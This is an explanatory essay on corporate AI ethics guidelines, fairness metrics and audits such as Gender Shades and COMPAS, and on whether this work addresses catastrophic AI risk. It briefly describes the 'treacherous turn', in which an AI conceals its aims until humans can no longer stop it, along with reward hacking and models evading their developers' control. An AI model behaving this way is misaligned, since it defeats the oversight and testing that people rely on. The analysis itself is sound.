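# Corporate AI ethics guidelines and fairness work as a response to catastrophic risk

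## Ethics guidelines, fairness work and catastrophic risk: what the terms mean

Around 2018, large technology companies began publishing statements of the values that should guide their work on artificial intelligence (AI) and assigning researchers to check whether their products treated different groups of people unequally. Both activities are called corporate AI ethics. Other researchers, at first mostly outside those companies, had already spent years studying the risk that an AI system might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or might escape human control altogether. Several of the companies that published ethics statements now also build the most capable AI systems, which raises the question of whether their ethics work offers any protection against such disasters.

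### Guidelines, fairness work and ethics teams

An AI ethics guideline is a published statement of the values a company or other body says its AI work will follow. Google issued a well-known one in 2018. It set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and a short list of applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes two project reviews to show how the company reached decisions under the principles.

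Fairness work means research, tools and reviews that measure and reduce unequal treatment of groups by an AI system. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a much-cited example, audited three commercial products that label photographed faces male or female. The photograph collections then used for such tests consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people, so the two researchers assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, each labelled by skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The worst product mislabelled 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women, while no product mislabelled more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men.

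Microsoft's product, one of the three, had an error rate of 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women, according to *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018). In June 2018 Microsoft announced that, by its own measurements, it had cut errors for people with darker skin "by up to 20 times". Its engineers had widened the set of training photographs, started to collect more, and refined the classifier.

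An ethics team is a group of employees whose main job is to apply ethics guidelines or do fairness work inside a company, whatever the group is called. One example is the team of Hanna Wallach, a senior researcher at Microsoft's New York laboratory. Her team was writing best practices for finding and reducing bias at every stage of a product's life, from the first idea to monitoring after release. She and her colleagues also advised the engineers on repairing the face classifier, but the engineers owned the product and made the changes.

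### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or the breakdown of a society. A California law, SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it more exactly as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are low for a catastrophe, since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. The list of causes narrows the definition more than the thresholds do. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or that evades the control of its developer or user. A model that guided someone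 through the release of a pathogen would be an example. In Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm reads the statute as aimed at such dangers rather than at bias, misinformation or privacy.

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Besides extinction, it covers futures in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or does well and then permanently ruins its prospects. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so extinction counts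 only if it comes too early. The standard AI example is a system more capable than any human, with goals that conflict with human welfare, which takes control and perhaps exterminates us.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, shows why someone might want a separate term for existential catastrophes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the largest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and the survivors' descendants could live on it throughout that time. A war that killed 99 per cent would be a catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if humanity never recovered.

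Bostrom calculated that an existential catastrophe would prevent at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length if Earth could otherwise support a billion people at a time for a billion years. Lowering the chance of such a catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save at least 100 million lives in expectation. He states that this result assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. A reader who rejects either assumption loses this reason to rank existential risk so far above other harms.

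### Two separate histories

Corporate ethics work grew out of complaints about systems already in use. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces research on biased data-driven systems to data mining specialists about fifteen years earlier. It credits much of the field's later growth to investigative journalism and to lawyers who argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. It singles out a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, an American news organisation, into a risk score that courts used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. The score was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but its false positive rate (the share of defendants who did not reoffend but were flagged as likely to) was almost twice as high for Black defendants. A published rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives,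 and False Analyses*, disputed the statistics and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in the score. Such disputes are hard to settle because fairness has several mathematical definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

A series of academic workshops on the subject became a regular conference, now called FAccT, in 2017, and *Gender Shades* appeared there the following year. By then the companies were also facing pressure from their own staff. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage through Project Maven, work that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest. They asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and announce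 a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that about a dozen employees resigned. The letter, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, spoke of "growing fears of biased and weaponized AI", so the employees saw discrimination and weapons as parts of one problem. Google then published its principles, which Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* presented as the company's response to the conflict.

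The employees' fear about weapons differs from the one in SB 53, though the two are easy to confuse. The employees objected to what Google itself would build for a known customer, and Google could meet that objection by turning down contracts. California's legislators were concerned that a stranger might use a general-purpose model to make a weapon. A developer cannot turn that person away in advance, so it has to find out what the model can do.

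AI safety, the field concerned with AI that escapes control, began with philosophers and with speculation about machines far more capable than any yet built. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as its originators. Bostrom's 2013 article listed both machine intelligence and advanced biotechnology as likely sources of existential risk. According to Andrus and colleagues, the researchers who took up the risk from machines worked on forecasting what AI would be able to do and on value alignment, the problem of making a system's programmed objective match what people actually want. Their support came partly from philanthropists interested in humanity's long-term survival. As late as 2021, the field had no conference of its own.

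Accounts differ on how far extinction figured in the technical work. Roytburg and Miller credit the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning the philosophers' concerns into engineering tasks, such as preventing "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. Yet *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states in its preface that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. These accounts can both be right. According to the preface, most work that might help against extinction also helps with smaller problems, and researchers prefer to explain the work in terms of those problems because they are more concrete. The absence of the word "extinction" from a document is therefore weak evidence about whether the work it describes could help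 prevent it.

Older writing often calls the concerns of AI ethics "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping these labels because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years rather than decades. He sees the difference as one of emphasis, with people in AI ethics mostly studying harms from present systems and people in AI safety mostly studying the possible loss of human control. Work on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) increasingly belongs to both. But in a sample of 6,442 conference papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes growing efforts to close this gap.

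### Three ways to fail against a risk

A company can run an honest, well-staffed programme and still do nothing to reduce a particular risk. It helps to separate the reasons because each needs a different fix.

The programme may not address the risk at all, which is a failure of scope. A team whose job is to compare error rates across skin types has no reason to ask whether a chatbot could coach someone through the synthesis of a nerve agent, and the question goes unasked if it is nobody else's job. Conversely, a developer could comply with every line of SB 53 and never discover that its face classifier fails on a third of darker-skinned women.

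A programme may also address a risk with methods that cannot detect it, as has happened in fairness research. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark collection of photographs that developers used before *Gender Shades*. A product that mislabelled 34.7 per cent of them would lose about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy on that collection (0.044 × 0.347 ≈ 0.015), little enough to pass for ordinary error. Engineers who wanted a product that worked for everyone would have seen nothing wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru exposed the problem by using different photographs and splitting the results by group. Detection is harder for researchers who study loss of control, because the system, unlike a face classifier, might hide the problem. Häggström describes the scenario that Bostrom named the "treacherous turn", in which a system conceals its aims or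 abilities for as long as humans could still stop it. Tests of the system's ordinary behaviour would then be reassuring even when the danger was greatest.

Finally, people may find the problem but have no power to act on it, which is a failure of authority. The Google employees who objected to Project Maven knew what the contract involved. They could sign a letter or leave, but they had no vote on whether to continue. Microsoft's bias experts had an easier time in the same year. Ece Kamar, another of the company's researchers, called repairing the face classifier mainly a technical challenge, one that better data and more careful measurement could go a long way to meet. A team's authority is tested only when its findings are expensive to act on. Nobody at Microsoft had to give up a sale or delay a launch for long, so the case is weak evidence of how much authority the bias experts held.

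Fixing one of these failures does not fix the others. A company can widen its ethics team's mandate without having a test that works, or have such a test without giving anyone the right to halt a release. SB 53 seems to reflect this, since it addresses each step separately. A large developer must explain how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against them, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews those safeguards as part of the decision to deploy. Only the last step concerns authority over a release, and it is the least demanding. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the developer chooses its own thresholds, and no clause requires it to hold a model back if the review goes badly.

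Most companies never presented fairness work as protection against extinction. Microsoft set out to narrow the differences in accuracy between groups of people, and judged itself by that aim. In its 2018 principles, Google promised to build and test systems for safety but did not mention extinction. It would be unreasonable to call either effort a failure for not protecting against extinction, since neither was meant to.

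It remains an open question whether fairness work and ethics guidelines can still help reduce catastrophic risk. The ARCHES preface's point about work that helps with both large and small problems is a reason not to rule this out in advance. Another question is whether this work has taken the place of something more effective, because a company, a regulator or the public assumed that an ethics programme meant somebody was also dealing with the larger dangers. Critics call the deliberate version "ethics washing", which means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible or avert regulation without changing conduct. But the substitution can also happen without bad faith, when a programme does its own job well and outsiders assume that the job is broader than it is.

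## What corporate AI ethics guidelines contain and leave out

Outsiders can check whether a company's ethics programme covers catastrophes by reading the company's own documents. Google's 2018 principles fill about a page. Microsoft has a similar list, and in 2022 it also published the internal rules its product teams had to follow, which show what words such as "fairness" and "safety" meant in practice.

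### Google's 2018 principles

Sundar Pichai announced Google's AI principles on 7 June 2018. 9to5Google (2018) reported that founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and other senior managers had been working on them since staff protests over Project Maven began.

Under the first of the seven objectives, social benefit, Google would go ahead with a project where it believed the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". The second commits the company to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", particularly those related to characteristics such as race, gender, income or religious belief. Google added that fair and unfair biases are not always easy to tell apart, and that the distinction varies between cultures.

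Under the third objective, safety, Google's engineers should avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm" and try to follow best practices in AI safety research. They should test systems in constrained environments and monitor them after release, though only "in appropriate cases". The fourth, accountability, covers opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal, as well as human direction and control of the technology. The fifth and sixth are privacy and scientific excellence.

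The seventh objective concerns how other people use the technology. Google promised to limit harmful or abusive applications and listed four factors for judging a likely use: the technology's main purpose and how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one; whether it is unique or generally available; the scale of its impact; and whether Google is supplying a general-purpose tool or building something for a particular customer.

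Google's list of applications it would not pursue includes weapons, meaning technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. It also includes surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The remaining entry is technologies likely to cause overall harm, but Google would still proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This is much the same test as the first objective.

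Google's principles leave a product team with much to work out. The words "appropriate" and "appropriately" occur six times in the objectives and exclusions, but the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate. It names no reviewer and sets no deadline. Google did hold reviews, though the principles do not specify how to run them.

In May 2024 Google's *AI Principles* still included the seven objectives and the list of excluded applications, which it said "may evolve". On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the whole text with three broader principles and dropped the list. In the current version, Google's *Our AI Principles*, fairness no longer has its own principle, but a line about testing and safeguards ends with a commitment to "avoid unfair bias".

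### Microsoft's principles and its Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft has six one-sentence principles, covering fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The fairness principle is "AI systems should treat all people fairly", and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* still had that wording in September 2026. It is vague enough that two engineers could disagree about almost any product and both claim to be following it.

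Microsoft released version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard to the public in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). The standard divides each principle into goals and most goals into numbered requirements, and it recommends tools for meeting them. It has 17 goals and 87 numbered requirements in all. The goals under accountability, for example, include impact assessments, data governance and human oversight (Microsoft, 2022).

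| Principle | Goals | Numbered requirements | Main duties of a product team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 5 | 26 | Assess the system's impact, show that it suits its purpose, check the data, plan human oversight |
| Transparency | 3 | 14 | Document abilities and limits, disclose that people are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | 3 | 25 | Compare groups on quality of service and on opportunities received, look for demeaning outputs |
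| Reliability and safety | 3 | 22 | Set acceptable error rates, plan for failures, monitor the system after release |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 0 | Comply with the company's separate privacy and security policies |
| Inclusiveness | 1 | 0 | Comply with the company's separate accessibility standards |

A team begins with an impact assessment, usually while it is still defining the product, and must get the required approvals before development starts. Microsoft's template has ten numbered rows for the stakeholders in each intended use, with columns for the possible benefits and harms to each stakeholder. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before every new release stage.

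Microsoft product teams must check whether their system is a "Sensitive Use" and, if so, report it to the Office of Responsible AI, a central ethics team, for further review. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a system qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The review programme handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

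For many of the goals, teams also write "Responsible Release Criteria", targets for the system to meet before release. Missing a target does not automatically stop a product. For example, if a system falls short of its criteria for human oversight, version 2 requires the team to consult the reviewers named in the impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. If evidence shows that a product is unfit for an intended use, discontinuing it is one of several permitted responses.

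Microsoft has since replaced version 2. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and rebuilt the Standard in the year before its 2026 report. The new Standard combines core requirements that always apply with extra ones for particular scenarios, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). The scenarios include frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), agents that act on a user's behalf, and emotionally sensitive conversations. For the first time, the Standard has a chapter on Microsoft's duties when it deploys AI that other companies built.

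### A hiring tool and a pathogen under the same clauses

One imaginary product is a recruitment tool that shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 18 per cent of female applicants. Another is a general-purpose model, sold as a research assistant, that can also correct the mistakes of someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen.

Google's 2018 objective on bias lists gender as a sensitive characteristic, so a reviewer would know at once that the recruitment tool's 12-point gap matters. It is harder to decide whether the gap is unjust. The team might argue that the men who applied had more relevant experience, and the principles contain no figure or procedure for settling the argument. The accountability objective does give rejected applicants a claim to some form of explanation and appeal.

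A Microsoft team working under version 2 would have had less freedom. Goal F2 applies to systems that directly affect the allocation of opportunities in seven areas, including employment. The team must identify the groups at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women, and check that its data represent them. It must then write down the maximum difference in selection rates it will aim for. With a limit of five percentage points, the recruitment tool would fail. The team would have to reconsider its training data, features, objective function and algorithm to narrow the gap, and consult a lawyer about the trade-offs. It would also have to document any factors that justify the remaining difference and publish that difference for customers.

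F2 still lets the team set its own limit and express it as an absolute or a relative difference. Suppose a more selective tool shortlists 3 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women. The two-point gap is well within a five-point limit, although men are three times as likely as women to be shortlisted. The clause therefore ensures that somebody measures the gap and records a target, but not that the gap is small. It also doesn't require the team to withhold a product that misses the target.

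The research assistant is a harder case for both companies. Google's weapons exclusion would rule out a tool commissioned to design a deadlier virus, because the tool's principal purpose would be to cause injury. The exclusion probably does not cover a research assistant, which has a different purpose. Google's safety objective refers to "unintended results", which describes a malfunction better than a correct answer to a malicious question. The commitment to best practices in AI safety research is more promising, because it could lead Google to adopt tests for dangerous knowledge once researchers had developed them, but the principles do not specify any such test.

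Google's seventh objective is the most relevant because it would require a reviewer to consider how easily someone could adapt the assistant to a harmful use and whether other models already offered the same help. Both questions are sensible for a model of this kind, but Google did not explain how to combine the answers or how much danger is too much.

The reviewer would then have to weigh benefits against risks. Suppose the assistant is certain to speed up medical research and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an outbreak that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the most likely toll is zero. Google referred to "likely" benefits and "foreseeable" risks but did not say whether a remote but enormous harm should count in proportion to its size. Two conscientious reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions and both cite the first objective.

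Microsoft's version 2 gives the team behind the research assistant one definite instruction, which is to refer the product to the Office of Responsible AI. Under the Sensitive Use triggers in the 2026 report, the team would have to do this because someone could foreseeably misuse the product to cause serious physical injury. Version 2 does not specify what the office should look for, and none of its requirements mentions weapons or pathogens.

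The Standard's clauses on reliability and safety are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. They require a team to define safe behaviour and acceptable error rates for its system's intended uses, and to predict and plan for failures, including false positives and false negatives. But helping someone grow a pathogen is not an intended use of the assistant, and accurate help would not count as an error. Under a purely error-based measure, a model that knew more microbiology would look safer. The Standard would allow a team to include "gives no help with weapons" in its definition of safe behaviour, but would not require it.

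Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, would be an obvious way to find the danger. Version 2 recommends it only once, for finding stereotyping or demeaning outputs. The rules on failures could be more useful once somebody had noticed the problem. A team must have a rollback plan and document how long it would take to withdraw the whole system or switch off a feature. Microsoft wrote this requirement for previously unknown failures in general, and it would help with a hosted model that turned out to be dangerous.

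Both companies now deal with such models in separate documents. Microsoft's frontier-model requirements set the same expectations for teams as its Frontier Governance Framework, first published in February 2025, which covers abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft has also brought in eight outside firms and government institutes with expertise in high-severity risks, including biological weapons, for its evaluations. Google's current principles refer to a Frontier Safety Framework. Under the present rules, a team with the imaginary research assistant would have more specific guidance than the word "safety".

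### What reviewers found in other guidelines

Three reviews show how far other guidelines resembled these two. They cover documents from 2019 or earlier, so their counts are now history.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents in five languages from existing lists of guidelines, Google searches and the references of what they found. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two researchers then grouped the tags that concerned ethics into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

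Jobin and colleagues found that the 60 guidelines that call for avoiding harm mainly used the word to mean discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Some also warned of deliberate misuse through cyberwarfare and hacking. Bodily injury could include the mass casualties from a released pathogen, but that does not show that any of the 60 documents was written with such a case in mind.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), a smaller study, compared 21 prominent guidelines from governments, researchers, industry and non-profit bodies; the later journal version covers 22. Hagendorff excluded most corporate policies and kept the few that press coverage had made well known, including Google's and Microsoft's. He generally counted a theme as present only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, but he relaxed this rule for short texts made up entirely of brief mentions.

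| Theme | Guidelines in the 2019 preprint (of 21) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 17 | 81% |
| Accountability | 17 | 81% |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 17 | 81% |
| Transparency, openness | 15 | 71% |
| Safety, cybersecurity | 15 | 71% |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 15 | 71% |
| Human oversight, control, auditing | 12 | 57% |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 2 | 10% |
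| Hidden costs, such as energy and low-paid labelling work | 1 | 5% |

These counts depend on the reader's judgement. Google's fourth objective is called "Be accountable to people", yet Hagendorff marked Google as covering human oversight but not accountability. A difference of one or two documents between themes therefore means little. He also noticed that engineers already had, or could develop, technical fixes for the most common themes. This fits Microsoft's Standard, which gives the team with the recruitment tool a procedure but mostly gives the team with the research assistant a referral.

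### Did every guideline ignore existential threats?

Hagendorff's preprint makes the much stronger claim that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats or the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He called this the most striking omission, but two documents in his sample count against the claim.

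The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of the risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". The principle is only one sentence long, but it should have qualified under Hagendorff's relaxed rule for short texts, because the whole document consists of such sentences and is 646 words long by his count.

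The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a less direct counterexample. It does not use the word "existential", but it is about AGI throughout. In it, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would harm humanity. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, because it feared a race that left no time for precautions. The Charter therefore discusses the danger at least in part, although a reader could fairly object that its concern is unsafe or badly used AGI rather than malevolent AGI.

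The oversight may have arisen because the table has no row for existential or catastrophic risk. The Charter's central concern appears as a mark under "safety, cybersecurity", the same mark that Google and Microsoft received. Jobin and colleagues included both the Charter and the Asilomar Principles in their 84 documents, but none of their eleven principles covers catastrophic risk separately either. They cited the Charter for ideas such as benefiting humanity and avoiding concentrations of power. We can't tell from either review how many guidelines addressed catastrophe, because neither counted it separately.

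Hagendorff suggested that the people who wrote the guidelines ignored the subject because most had a background in computer science, while fear of superintelligence was more common among people without technical experience. The OpenAI Charter also fits this explanation poorly, since it came from a laboratory that employed many AI engineers. So does *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, another document in his sample, which OpenAI issued with several research centres, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

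His claim holds up better if it is limited to companies. Neither Google's 2018 principles nor Microsoft's six mention extinction or catastrophe, and both clear counterexamples came from organisations that described themselves as non-profits at the time. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) checked 112 documents for 25 ethical topics and found that those from private companies covered the narrowest range. Hagendorff's figures also show a narrower range for industry, whose guidelines covered an average of 9.1 themes, compared with 10.5 for those from science.

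However, Schiff and colleagues also found that all three sectors neglected existential risk. Governments and campaigning organisations mostly omitted it even though they had no AI products to sell, so commercial caution is unlikely to be the only reason company principles leave it out.

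## What fairness work measures

A Microsoft product team working under version 2 of the company's standard had to write down the largest gap between groups that it would accept, but that gap can be measured in several ways, and a tool can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. For a tool that flags patients who probably have a certain illness, a reviewer could compare groups by how often the tool flags people, how often it flags healthy people by mistake, or how often its flags are right.

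### Definitions of equal treatment

In the formulas below, Y is 1 if a person has the condition and 0 if not. Ŷ is 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if not, and A is the person's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the system flags a person in group a.

Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This definition suits decisions such as hiring, where the law may expect employers to select from different groups at similar rates. A university course reader, Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, includes the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's looser rule that no group's acceptance rate should be less than 80 per cent of the highest group's. The imaginary recruitment tool that shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women would fail, because 18 is 60 per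 cent of 30. The more selective tool, with its two-point gap, would fail too. Demographic parity makes less sense for an illness that is more common in one group, since a diagnostic tool could satisfy it only by missing sick people or flagging healthy ones.

Equal error rates take account of who has the condition. The system must wrongly flag the same share of the people without it, and miss the same share of the people with it:

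P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The first line compares false positive rates (FPR), and the second compares false negative rates. One minus the false negative rate is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people with the condition whom the system identifies. ProPublica complained that the court risk score, COMPAS, failed this test.

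Equal predictive value requires a flag to be right equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV). According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended its product on this ground. Each side had an understandable reason to think its test was the right one. A judge wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding the label.

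### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a group has N members and a share p of them have the condition. This share is the group's base rate. The system correctly flags TPR × p × N people and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and, solving for the false positive rate,

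FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova published this relation, writing TPR as one minus the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives. Better software cannot avoid this, because the equation follows from how the four numbers are defined.

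An example with two groups of 2,000 people shows the size of the effect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 400 |
| People without it | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Correctly flagged (TPR 0.7) | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged (PPV 0.8) | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 43.8% | 17.5% |

In both groups, the tool's flags are right 80 per cent of the time and it catches 70 per cent of cases. Yet a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. The tool also fails demographic parity.

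The company could equalise the false positive rates in several ways, but each has a drawback. It could flag more people in group B, but at a false positive rate of 17.5 per cent it would wrongly flag 280 people, and half of all flags there would be wrong. It could flag fewer people in group A, but if PPV stayed at 0.8 it would then catch only 17.5 per cent of the sick people in that group. A more accurate test for group A would be best for patients, but it would still not satisfy every definition of fairness. With 700 correct flags and about 44 wrong ones, a flag would be right 94 per cent of the time in group A and 80 per cent in group B.

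The same arithmetic explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. In the Broward County data that ProPublica used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended. Even if PPV and TPR were equal for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which widens the gap. So Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair.

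Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give a probability rather than a yes or no. They considered three requirements. The first is that scores are calibrated, so that in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent have the condition being predicted. The second is that people with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people without it. All three can be met together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

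This follows from a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the condition and x the average score of people without it, and suppose x and y are the same in both groups. Then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, when the system is always right and always certain. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system that nearly meets all the conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

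Neither proof establishes which definition a company should choose. Chouldechova notes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and she calculates how a gap in error rates affects time in custody under a simple sentencing rule. If a flag adds 100 days in custody, people who would never have reoffended serve an extra 17.5 days on average in group A and 4.4 days in group B. This is a strong reason to care about false positives when a flag leads to punishment, but when it leads to help, such as a nurse's visit, the people the system misses have the most to lose.

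The proofs also take the base rates as given. Courts usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so if the police watch one group more closely, its measured base rate will be too high. A score could then satisfy equal predictive value and still bring police bias into court decisions.

### Gender Shades: the errors behind an average

The face classifiers audited in *Gender Shades* did much worse on darker-skinned women. No theorem made this gap unavoidable, because a face classifier can be nearly error-free, at least for some people. The full results also include the other groups and the overall averages.

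| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the portraits but at least 61 per cent of each product's errors. Splitting the results by skin type alone, or by gender alone, would have shown a problem but understated it. Face++, a Chinese product, had a 16.5 per cent error rate for darker-skinned people as a whole, even though it did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the figures fit a simpler reading, the share of each group that the product mislabelled.)

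Differences in the photographs may have contributed to the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African members of parliament, whose portraits were consistent and who included people of both skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8 per cent for Microsoft, 36.0 per cent for Face++ and 33.1 per cent for IBM, so differences between countries' photographs could not account for the whole gap. The audit did not establish the cause. Skin colour might matter directly, or it might be associated with face shapes and styles of appearance that were rare in the training photographs.

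Auditors repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women. This pattern suggests that public embarrassment helped, though the companies might have improved their products anyway.

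In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that claimed to infer gender, age and emotional state from a face, and it gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. According to Silicon Republic's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition tech in push for ‘responsible AI’*, experts inside and outside the company had raised concerns about privacy and about how to define an emotion. Microsoft kept the technology in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, which describes objects to people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022). Comparing error rates could show that the classifier worked badly for some women, but not whether a company should sell software that guesses people's gender at all.

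### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

In the other audit, the software worked as designed and was still biased. US hospitals used it to choose patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

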